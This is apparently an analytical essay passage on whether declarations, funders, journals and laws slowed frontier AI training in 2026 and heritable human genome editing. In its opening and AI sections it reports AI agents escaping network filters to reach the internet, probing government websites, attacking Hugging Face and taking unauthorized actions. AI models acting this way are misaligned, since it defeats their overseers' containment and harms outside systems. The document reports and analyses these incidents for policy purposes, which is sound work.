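The second pause came after an agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters on 20 September and reached a public chatbot service. The agent had been training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to run, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It stopped the affected run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced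 the wider halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

OpenAI restarted on 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

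OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after it resumed training, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A regulator might have kept the pause in force until someone outside the company had examined the safeguards.

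### Incidents or declarations

The pauses came after *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, so the letter may have contributed to them. But OpenAI first restricted its research immediately after the break-in, before the letter appeared, and the break-in probably also led many people to sign the letter. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra and mentioned no declaration, though the word "pacing" in the announcement's title may echo the letter.

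A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that incidents led to OpenAI's pause more than the letter did. Both companies had endorsed the letter. In mid-August, with OpenAI's pause under way, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had incidents of its own, some involving models that were deliberately running without their usual safeguards. It paused some work in response, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September. If the letter had been the main cause, the two companies should have paused at about the same time and for similar reasons, but each paused after incidents with its own models.

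Declarations may still have had an indirect effect. The Critical threshold was in force before anyone at OpenAI knew what Astra could do, and warnings from scientists had helped make such thresholds respectable. An incident is also more likely to lead to a pause if staff have already decided what would justify one. But the break-in and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the embarrassment of the break-in.

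### The call to slow down in September

The heads of the leading companies then called for a slowdown themselves. In mid-September, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Hassabis also backed the call.

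Amodei used "pacing" to mean that developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps. The first was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. The second required companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and the third required governments to coordinate worldwide.

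OpenAI's second pause began about a week after the essay, but the company attributed it to the agent that had reached the internet. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that the call had an effect. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

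Anthropic lost time against its competitors by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, the delay would use up half of it. Amodei announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", the title of the letter he had signed in July.

Even so, the declaration may not have caused the delay. The man who decided on the delay had also signed the letter and written the September call, so all three may reflect what he already believed. The delay also fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February of considering a delay if it was ahead and the danger was significant. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic's customers also lost nothing immediately, because the delay did not affect models already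 on sale.

Hassabis and Musk have not announced comparable delays. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's disclosure the same day with a proposal for the whole industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they grew more confident in safety. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it crossed each new threshold.

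OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is more precise than "more powerful than GPT-4", the phrase in the 2023 letter, but Pachocki conceded that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss some of what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them on its own private code. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

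### Employees who think the models are unsafe

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

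These employees know the models better than outside critics do, and many would profit from a release, so their doubts deserve some weight. But the report does not establish how many such employees there are, and they disagree about what to do.

Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic rightly objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. An unreleased model can also speed up development of the next one, which was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them has therefore held back its products more than its research.

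### Would stopping alone achieve anything?

The companies say that if one of them stops alone, a less careful developer will take the lead. Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about wider deliberation (quoted from a news report in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable".

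Every company can argue that its own pause would not stop the others, including companies that their rivals consider careless. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to Google and all three to China, and each can be right. If they all act on this argument, nobody slows down, even if all of them would prefer to. The argument therefore supports a common rule much better than it supports carrying on, and a company that uses it should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals.

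The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI stopped important work twice in 2026 and is still among the leaders, so a company can evidently survive a pause of two weeks, but this does not show that it could survive a pause of two years.

Amodei's own theory of competition makes the argument less convincing. He believes in a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good staff and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He also thinks this works best for the leading company. If he is right, a leading company that pauses might influence its rivals as well as lose some of its lead. He could answer that rivals copy easy practices, such as publishing a risk report, much more readily than demanding ones. The delay at his company, Anthropic, is a test of this. Anthropic plans to start training again in January, so the other labs have until then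 to copy the delay.

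## What funders, investors and journals did

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to delay its next model. Most university laboratories are less independent because they rely on grants, and a funder that agrees with a scientific recommendation can make following it a condition of funding.

### How a grant condition works

The NIH, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, sets the terms of its grants in a policy statement. Simon Fraser University's *NIH Policies* explains that universities accept these terms when they accept the money. If the terms exclude an experiment, the NIH can turn down an application to fund it.

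Once a project starts, the university does much of the supervision. The NIH requires institutions that work with recombinant DNA to set up a biosafety committee, and it approves the committee's members (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

Under NIH's *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*, the agency can respond to a breach of a grant's terms by withholding payments, refusing to cover the cost of the forbidden work, ending the grant or starting proceedings to exclude the recipient from federal funding. It usually suspends a grant first, to give the recipient a chance to correct the problem. If it ends a grant over a serious breach, the decision stays in a federal database for five years, and officials must consider it before they give the recipient another large award. The recipient is normally the university,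 not the individual scientist. The university therefore has its own reason to enforce the terms, because one laboratory's breach can endanger other laboratories' grants.

A grant condition is binding in a way that no summit statement is, but only on people who take the money.

### Public money for embryo editing

Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to its spending laws. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. On 28 April 2015 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, went further and announced that the agency would "not fund any use of gene-editing technologies in human embryos".

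Collins was responding to Junjiu Huang's experiment on the beta-thalassaemia gene, published ten days earlier. The first summit was seven months away, so its statement cannot have caused the refusal. Scientific American's *Ban DNA Editing Human Embryos, NIH Says* described the refusal as long-standing policy, and NIH's announcement (2015) cited the Dickey-Wicker amendment, the agency's own older guidelines and the powers of the drug regulator. Collins did appeal to a consensus, writing that people had viewed editing the germline for clinical purposes "almost universally as a line that should not be crossed", but he named no statement by scientists. NIH's current terms, in *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban*, still cite his 2015 announcement and none of the summits.

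The summit committees and the NIH disagreed about laboratory research. Collins objected mainly on behalf of children, for example because the next generation cannot consent, but his refusal also covers research on embryos that nobody will transfer to a womb. All three summit committees endorsed that research. In August 2017 an international group of genetics organisations asked for public funding of gene editing research, The Verge reported, but opposed pregnancies with edited embryos for now. The NIH still refuses. It could not have fully reversed its position on its own, because only Congress can lift the Dickey-Wicker amendment, but there is no sign that the scientists' advice made it more willing to pay. There is therefore little reason to think the summit statements influenced American funding in either direction.

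There is less evidence from China. Zou and colleagues report that the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, bans public funding for heritable editing and checks that embryo research projects comply with the rules. They do not say when the ban began. In its *Statement on Claim of Human Embryo Gene-Edited Babies*, the NSFC appealed to Chinese law and scientific integrity in condemning He Jiankui. It did not mention any summit or announce any new condition for grants.

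The foundation's application rules for 2026 do not mention genome editing either. They require ethical review of research on people, make the applicant's institution responsible for having a review system, and exclude anyone serving a ban from publicly funded research for an ethical breach. China's 2024 ethics guideline, written by a national ethics committee rather than the foundation, does borrow wording from the 2015 summit statement.

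Neither country's funding bar covers private money. The Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Statement on Gene Editing Highlights Need for Stronger US Stance* pointed this out when Collins made his announcement. Progress Educational Trust, the British charity that publishes BioNews, reported that private firms could legally edit embryos in several American states. Dieter Egli's laboratory has since edited embryos more than once.

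### What a funding restriction did to stem cell research

Few laboratories edit embryos, so it is hard to measure how many more would have if public money had been available. An earlier American restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research affected a larger field. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on existing stem cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones.

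Scientists could still use private or state money for the new lines if they kept that work separate from anything the federal government funded. In practice, they needed a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. MIT Technology Review described a team that had hoped to be running within months but still could not start its full programme four years later.

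To estimate the policy's effect, economists had to work out what American scientists would have produced without it. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. For each year, they counted how many later papers by American scientists, and how many by scientists elsewhere, cited these 16. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field had also taken off in the United States in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

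RNA interference served as the comparison field because American scientists might have lost ground to other countries even without the policy, as more countries invested in biology. If they lost more ground in stem cells than in RNA interference, the difference is the estimated effect of the policy.

Overall, American stem cell output was 35% to 40% below the expected level, but the shortfall varied a good deal over time:

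- In 2001 it was about 51%.
- In 2002 and 2003 it was about 59%.
- From 2004 to 2007 it averaged 29%.
- By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

The figure for 2001 is odd, because most of that year's papers must have come from work that began before Bush's announcement in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty. The new administration had put grant applications for this research on hold, and nobody knew what it would decide. Scientists may therefore have held back before any rule existed because they expected a restriction.

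Scientists at the 25 leading American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. Those at the leading universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while scientists at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could find donors; Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million in donations by 2006. After 2001, the policy had no measurable effect on papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners. State governments later contributed large sums, but their first grants came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

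Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a milder conclusion. They counted all 1,847 papers on these cells published from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of these papers, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 papers came out in the first five years, so even a steep fall in those years would barely change the total for the decade. Vakili and colleagues also accept that the United States lost ground in creating new cell lines, the work that the policy targeted most directly.

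The same figures can be used to compare withholding money with stricter limits. Ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, restricted the research more tightly, typically by making some of it illegal. They produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries that object to this research may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. There was no such gap in the United States, where scientists could look for other funding.

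A funding bar on embryo editing probably works much as the stem cell restriction did, delaying the research and concentrating it among people with rich backers. The stem cell restriction met much more opposition from scientists, who wanted to study the new lines and worked hard to get around the rules. Most scientists agree that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so few will look for private money to do it, but a few would be enough for it to happen.

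### The embryo editing companies

Palmgren (2025) reports in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* that Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics in New York, argued that private companies had to do embryo editing work because of limits on academic funding and the rules academics face. If Tie is right, the bar on public money has helped move this work into companies. Companies can be less open than universities, and when Palmgren wrote, neither Manhattan Genomics nor its rival Preventive had disclosed which diseases or editing techniques it would work on.

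WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported in 2026 on three companies with such plans, two of which had closed.

Preventive, the surviving company, emerged in October 2025 with $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Katherine Long, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates as a place to work. She also reported that its executives had privately spoken of a couple who wanted to take part. Lucas Harrington, the founder, called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the technology was safe.

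Manhattan Genomics operated for about four months. Tie announced in March 2026 that it had closed because of a "cofounder conflict", and told WIRED that investors had got their money back. The other founder, Eriona Hysolli, blamed disagreements over a separate entity of the same name in the Cayman Islands. Tie has started a successor, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow the rules there.

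Bootstrap Bio, in California, stopped work in late 2025 because it ran out of money. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, said it had promising laboratory results but "couldn't get enough investors interested".

The May 2025 call for a ten-year moratorium did not stop investors from entering the field. In June Armstrong announced that he was looking to invest in embryo editing companies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics launched in August and Preventive in October. None of the founders of the closed companies blamed the call. It might have contributed to Bootstrap's failure if investors avoided a business that three professional organisations had condemned, but they may simply have doubted that Bootstrap would make money. Denecke did not give their reasons. Foong's account of the call, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable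 Human Genome Editing*, names no funder or investor that promised to follow it.

Harrington's promise to wait for evidence of safety matches the first condition of the 2015 summit statement, but this is only a weak sign that the statement influenced him, because a company that hopes to sell a procedure to parents needs evidence of safety anyway. Legal limits have had a clearer effect on these companies' plans. A clause in US spending bills stops the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos, which gives companies a reason to consider working abroad.

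Investors may also push the work beyond the uses the academies had in mind. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disorder on to every embryo. Harrington has suggested that editing could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per treatment cycle. At that price, a dozen American couples a year would bring in at most $60,000, far too little to repay a $30 million investment. A company would need many more customers, abroad or among couples who could have used embryo testing instead, or would have to offer more than preventing rare diseases.

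At a meeting of investors and scientists in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, showed a slide that described germline modification as "Only for Enhancement". Berry thought that someone with good funding could transfer edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The organisations that called for a moratorium had estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, wants to begin with couples who have no other way to avoid a serious disease, but would consider extending editing to older women with few embryos if it proved safe.

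Patent licences can put conditions on companies that don't need grants. The Broad Institute licenses several CRISPR technologies, including the newer base and prime editing, and told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification". A company that broke this condition could lose the right to use the technology. Eric Lander, the institute's former head, led the 2019 call for a moratorium, but that does not show that the licence terms resulted from it. The restriction is limited, because non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research, and a patent has no force in a country that has not granted it.

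### What journals can refuse

Journals cannot stop an experiment, but they can discourage unethical work by refusing to publish it. Researchers get much of the credit for their work through publication, and they need publications to win jobs and grants. A refusal has much less effect if another journal accepts the paper.

*Nature* and *Science* both declined Huang's 2015 paper on gene editing in embryos, and a less prominent journal, *Protein & Cell*, published it that April. Its managing editor, Xiaoxue Zhang, told critics that publication was "the sounding of an alarm" about the need to restrain such editing, not an endorsement, Progress Educational Trust reported. Huang lost little by the refusals. According to Zou and colleagues, both *Nature* and *Science* later published several articles about his experiment, and *Nature* named him among the important scientific figures of the year.

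When the two journals refused this kind of research, there was no summit statement for them to enforce. Eight months later, the first summit committee endorsed it. Scientists published more than ten papers on editing human embryos in the next five years, and *Nature* itself later published Egli's base editing study. Leading journals now accept laboratory research of the kind the summits allowed. The summit statements recommended limits on research, but they may also have helped it go ahead by making editors more comfortable with it.

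Editors had clearer grounds for rejecting He Jiankui's paper. MIT Technology Review, which obtained the manuscript and printed excerpts in December 2019, reported that he had sent it to *Nature* and to *JAMA*, an American medical journal. Neither published it. He didn't get the formal credit he had hoped for, but the twins had already been born and he had described the experiment at the Hong Kong summit. Without a published paper, other scientists also had more difficulty checking what he had done to the children's DNA.

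Journals' threat to refuse papers works best on scientists who want an academic career, who are also the most likely to depend on grants and university ethics committees. It has little effect on a clinic that only needs customers. Even academics can now reach the public without an editor's approval, as Egli's team did by posting its results online first.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers don't depend on research grants or journals. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The sale raised about $81 billion, roughly 2,700 times Preventive's $30 million. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud computing companies, which build many of the data centres AI needs, were on track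 to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

No public agency pays enough of the cost of training AI models to restrict the work through funding conditions, as the NIH does in medical research. A government can attach safety conditions to its grants for university AI research, but a company that trains its models with shareholders' money does not have to accept them.

Investors could also set conditions. For example, a bank might lend only to developers that keep to a published safety framework, and demand early repayment if they abandon it. None of the main AI declarations since 2015 includes a call for investors or lenders to do this. One lender would also find it hard to do alone, because a company could borrow from another.

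Shareholders may have even less influence than lenders. At Anthropic, a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board, which a trust controls, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026). New shareholders could not outvote the founders, whether they wanted the company to slow down or objected to the delay that Dario Amodei announced eleven days after the sale.

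Journals can do just as little to restrain AI development by refusing to publish. AI researchers publish papers, but a company can release a model without one, as OpenAI did with Astra. Rejecting a paper about Astra would not have delayed the model's training or release.

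## Whether the genome editing statements became law

A law applies to everyone in a country, whereas grant conditions and journal refusals affect only people who need grants or publications. The 2020 survey *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by Françoise Baylis and three colleagues, covered 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. None of those policies explicitly permitted heritable editing. The table combines the survey's results with the breakdown in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

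| Policy in the 96 countries | Heritable editing | Germline editing research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

The legal barrier is weaker than these totals suggest. Twenty-one of the 96 countries had no clear rule against heritable editing, and another ten had no relevant policy, so a doctor could have looked for a legal gap in 31 of the 106 countries surveyed. Besides legislation, the survey counted guidelines and professional codes, some of which carry no penalty.

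The right-hand column fits the summit statements poorly. All three summit committees endorsed germline editing research, but twice as many countries prohibited it as explicitly permitted it. Canada and Brazil, for example, ban both research and clinical use. If legislators had been following the scientists' advice, more of them would have treated the two differently, as the scientists did.

### Many of the bans came first

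The most important international ban is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine. It allows doctors to alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of the patient's descendants. Twenty-nine countries had ratified it by 2020, all of them before the first summit. Germany, Britain, Canada and Panama had not ratified it but had national bans before the summit, so the summit statements could not have caused the bans in at least 33 countries.

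*Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) give the wording of many national rules. Some of the main ones are listed here by date, with the two events that might have influenced them.

| Date | Law or event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Germany and Britain prohibit heritable editing in laws on embryos |
| 1997 | Oviedo Convention |
| 2004 | Canada bans any change to an embryo that descendants could inherit |
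| 2007 | Panama makes genetic manipulation a crime, except against genetic defects or serious illness |
| 3 December 2015 | **First summit statement** |
| 8 December 2015 | Benin bans every fertility technique that its new children's code does not mention |
| 18 December 2015 | United States stops its drug regulator from considering trials |
| May 2018 | Burundi restricts genetic manipulation in a health law |
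| November 2018 | **Birth of the gene-edited twins becomes public** |
| 2020 | China makes implanting an edited embryo a crime |
| July 2026 | Japan passes its law against gene-edited babies |

The fact that a law came after the statement is weak evidence that the statement influenced it. Benin's law came five days later, which is too short a time to draft a children's code. Burundi's law came more than two years later but shows no trace of the statement. It forbids manipulation that would "denature the human species" or contribute to the "programmed selection of individuals". Nearly the same phrases appear in an undated Congolese ethics guideline, so Burundi's legislators probably borrowed from their neighbours or from a source that both countries used.

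### The American spending clause

The American ban is a clause in the yearly law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator. It first appeared in a House of Representatives bill on 17 June 2015, almost six months before the first summit. According to Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, the bill brought Congress into the debate that Junjiu Huang's embryo experiment had started that April. The bill also required the FDA to set up a committee, including religious experts, to review a forthcoming report on embryos with three genetic parents. President Obama signed the clause into law on 18 December, fifteen days after the summit statement.

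There is no sign that the summit's statement helped the clause through its last two weeks, although Congress could have dropped the clause after hearing from the summit. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) argue in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* that Congress cut short a national conversation in which the summit played an important part. The summit committee had wanted to keep the question open, but Congress told the regulator not to look at any applications.

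To start a drug trial in the United States, a sponsor sends the FDA an application, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. Reardon described the June 2015 bill as a ban on spending money to evaluate applications for heritable changes. By itself, such a ban could have backfired, because the FDA could not object to an application it could not evaluate, and the trial might have become lawful after 30 days.

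The present wording closes this loophole. In the version for fiscal year 2027, published by the U.S. Congress, section 734 stops the FDA from acknowledging an application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification", and any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". The 30-day period therefore never begins, so the trial cannot lawfully start. The word "created" also covers embryos that researchers make from edited eggs or sperm.

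The clause still leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It does not affect privately funded laboratory research, which needs no FDA application if nobody intends a pregnancy.
- It creates no new crime. A doctor who went ahead without an application would be breaking the ordinary law on unapproved drugs.
- It does not stop an American company from running a trial in a country with looser rules.
- It lasts only as long as the funding law, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

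The clause may cover more than its supporters needed. It also blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement, the technique behind the embryos with three genetic parents, although that technique involves no editing. Mitochondrial replacement swaps faulty mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy) for healthy ones from a donor, and the clause applies because mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own.

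Congress has renewed the clause repeatedly. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) published text for fiscal year 2026 with the same wording. Congressional leaders attached that text to the bill that reopened the government in November 2025, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA funding deal restricts hemp, requires study of Food for Peace transfer*. The House passed the 2027 version, which includes the clause, on 4 June 2026, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* by Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026). It passed by 213 votes to 210, according to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026).

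The 2027 version was not yet law on 7 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had published its own bill for the FDA in November, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final version. The government faced a shutdown that Friday, and House Republicans were proposing a temporary funding law that would last until 31 March, according to Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026). Temporary funding laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the clause very probably remains in force for now. But its renewal depends on negotiations over other matters, including a dispute about farm policy.

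Some companies would like Congress to drop the clause. Cathy Tie's start-up, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Even with good evidence, the company could not lawfully test an edited embryo in a pregnancy in the United States while the clause remains in force.

### Did the statements help to keep the American ban?

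Even if the statements did not create the bans, they may have helped preserve them by giving legislators a respectable reason to keep them. This is plausible because a politician who wants to keep a ban would rather cite the national academies than a personal dislike of the technology. The 2019 debate is a good test because the American ban nearly ended.

On 23 May 2019 a House subcommittee approved a funding bill without the clause, which its chairman, the Democrat Sanford Bishop, had removed because he was torn about it. On 4 June the full committee restored it by a voice vote. The vote came about six months after the twins were announced and less than three months after Eric Lander's group had called for a moratorium in *Nature*, so legislators had plenty of scientific warnings to quote.

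Neither of two detailed news reports of the congressional debate over the embryo editing clause mentions anyone quoting the scientists' statements. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reported that supporters presented the clause as a barrier to experiments like He Jiankui's. Robert Aderholt, the Republican who had introduced the clause in 2015 and now reintroduced it, said that editing embryos had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* reported that another Republican, Jeff Fortenberry, whose daughter had needed 12 operations for heart defects, credited medical progress with her survival but warned against leaving ethics to "maverick bioengineers".

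The Democrats who accepted the clause gave different reasons. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, supported it reluctantly. She disliked what she called a "blanket denial" of applications without regard to their merits, and thought Congress had a moral duty to let science prevent children's deaths. She and Bishop thought the committees responsible for health policy should settle the matter, not a committee that writes spending bills. Bishop came to see the clause as a safeguard until they did. A legislator could want to postpone the decision for these reasons without having read a statement from any summit.

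Some scientists and ethicists also lobbied Congress to drop the clause so that the FDA could review applications as it does for any other new treatment. Others wanted an exception for mitochondrial replacement and a continued ban on editing. A scientist could support dropping the clause and still agree with the summit committees, because the FDA could refuse the applications it reviewed. But legislators could have found expert support for keeping the clause or for dropping it.

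The statements may still have had some influence. News reports quote only a small part of a debate, and Aderholt's remark about unknowns resembles the summits' concern about safety. The lack of a more favourable statement may also have mattered. If the academies had declared in 2018 that heritable editing was ready for trials, Bishop would have had a much better argument for leaving the clause out. But the clause's supporters mentioned a well-known scandal rather than the statements, and the debate offers no good evidence that they would have voted differently without the statements.

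### China before and after the twins

China already had a weak rule against heritable editing in 2018. In 2003 two ministries had issued ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cell research which, according to Zou and colleagues, prohibited clinical trials of the kind He Jiankui carried out. The guidelines set no criminal penalty for violations, and breaking administrative rules like these often led to nothing worse than a warning or public criticism.

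Prosecutors therefore had to use Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which prohibits practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui under that article and sentenced him to three years in prison. The charge would not have applied to a licensed fertility specialist who edited the embryos in the same way.

China's legislature then filled the gap. In May 2020 it added an article to the Civil Code on medical and scientific research involving human genes and embryos. That December it made it a specific crime for anyone, including licensed doctors, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

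The timing suggests that the scandal drove these changes. Chinese scientists had helped to organise the 2015 summit, so officials could easily have known its conclusions, but China did not make heritable editing a crime in the next three years. It did so within about two years of the twins' birth becoming public. Zou and colleagues also describe the new laws as a quick response to the case. The crime matches the summits' distinction between editing an embryo in a laboratory and using it for a pregnancy, but the 2003 guidelines had made much the same distinction twelve years before the first summit.

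Experts had more influence once officials were looking for advice. Chinese journals published fewer than ten articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015 and 205 in 2019. The Ministry of Justice funded five research projects on the subject in 2019. In May of that year, several leading Chinese ethicists published an article in *Nature* proposing reforms, including better monitoring and registration of research. Two months later, the government approved a plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology.

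That committee's medical branch wrote the 2024 guideline that repeats the 2015 summit's conditions almost word for word. This is the clearest sign of a summit statement's influence on any country's rules. Scientists wrote the conditions to hold research back, but the guideline uses them to describe when China might consider clinical research. Zou and colleagues find the guideline more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy. The prohibition was already in the Criminal Law, which the guideline cannot override, so a trial would presumably also require the legislature to change the crime it created in 2020.

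### South Africa and Britain

South Africa has moved further towards permitting heritable editing. In May 2024 its health department published research ethics guidelines that, according to Zou and colleagues, are more encouraging about it than other countries are. The guidelines set conditions for such research, much as the American academies did in 2017.

A guideline cannot permit what a statute forbids, so the meaning of South Africa's health law matters. Section 57 of the law, which Baylis and colleagues reproduce, forbids manipulating genetic material in embryos for reproductive cloning. It defines this as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Read literally, the definition covers an edited embryo that a doctor transfers to a womb. But the section's heading mentions only cloning, and a researcher could argue that Parliament meant to ban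 copying people, not repairing a faulty gene. South Africans are still discussing what the rule should be. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue about whether heritable editing could become ethically and socially acceptable, and for what purposes.

Britain still bans pregnancies with edited embryos, although the debate has shifted. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which Parliament amended in 2008, lets doctors transfer only embryos with unaltered DNA, and the fertility regulator cannot license an exception. Parliament did not relax the ban after the Nuffield Council's favourable report in 2018. Base editing experiments at Kathy Niakan's Cambridge laboratory raised the question again in June 2026, and KSL called the ethical debate "far from settled".

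Parliament made an exception in 2015, when it allowed mitochondrial donation to prevent serious disease after years of scientific review and public consultation. Supporters of embryo editing could follow the same route, but they would have to persuade elected politicians as well as a committee of experts. Neither permissive nor cautious expert advice has changed British law on embryo editing, so it is hard to credit either for the ban's survival.

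### Proposals for international oversight

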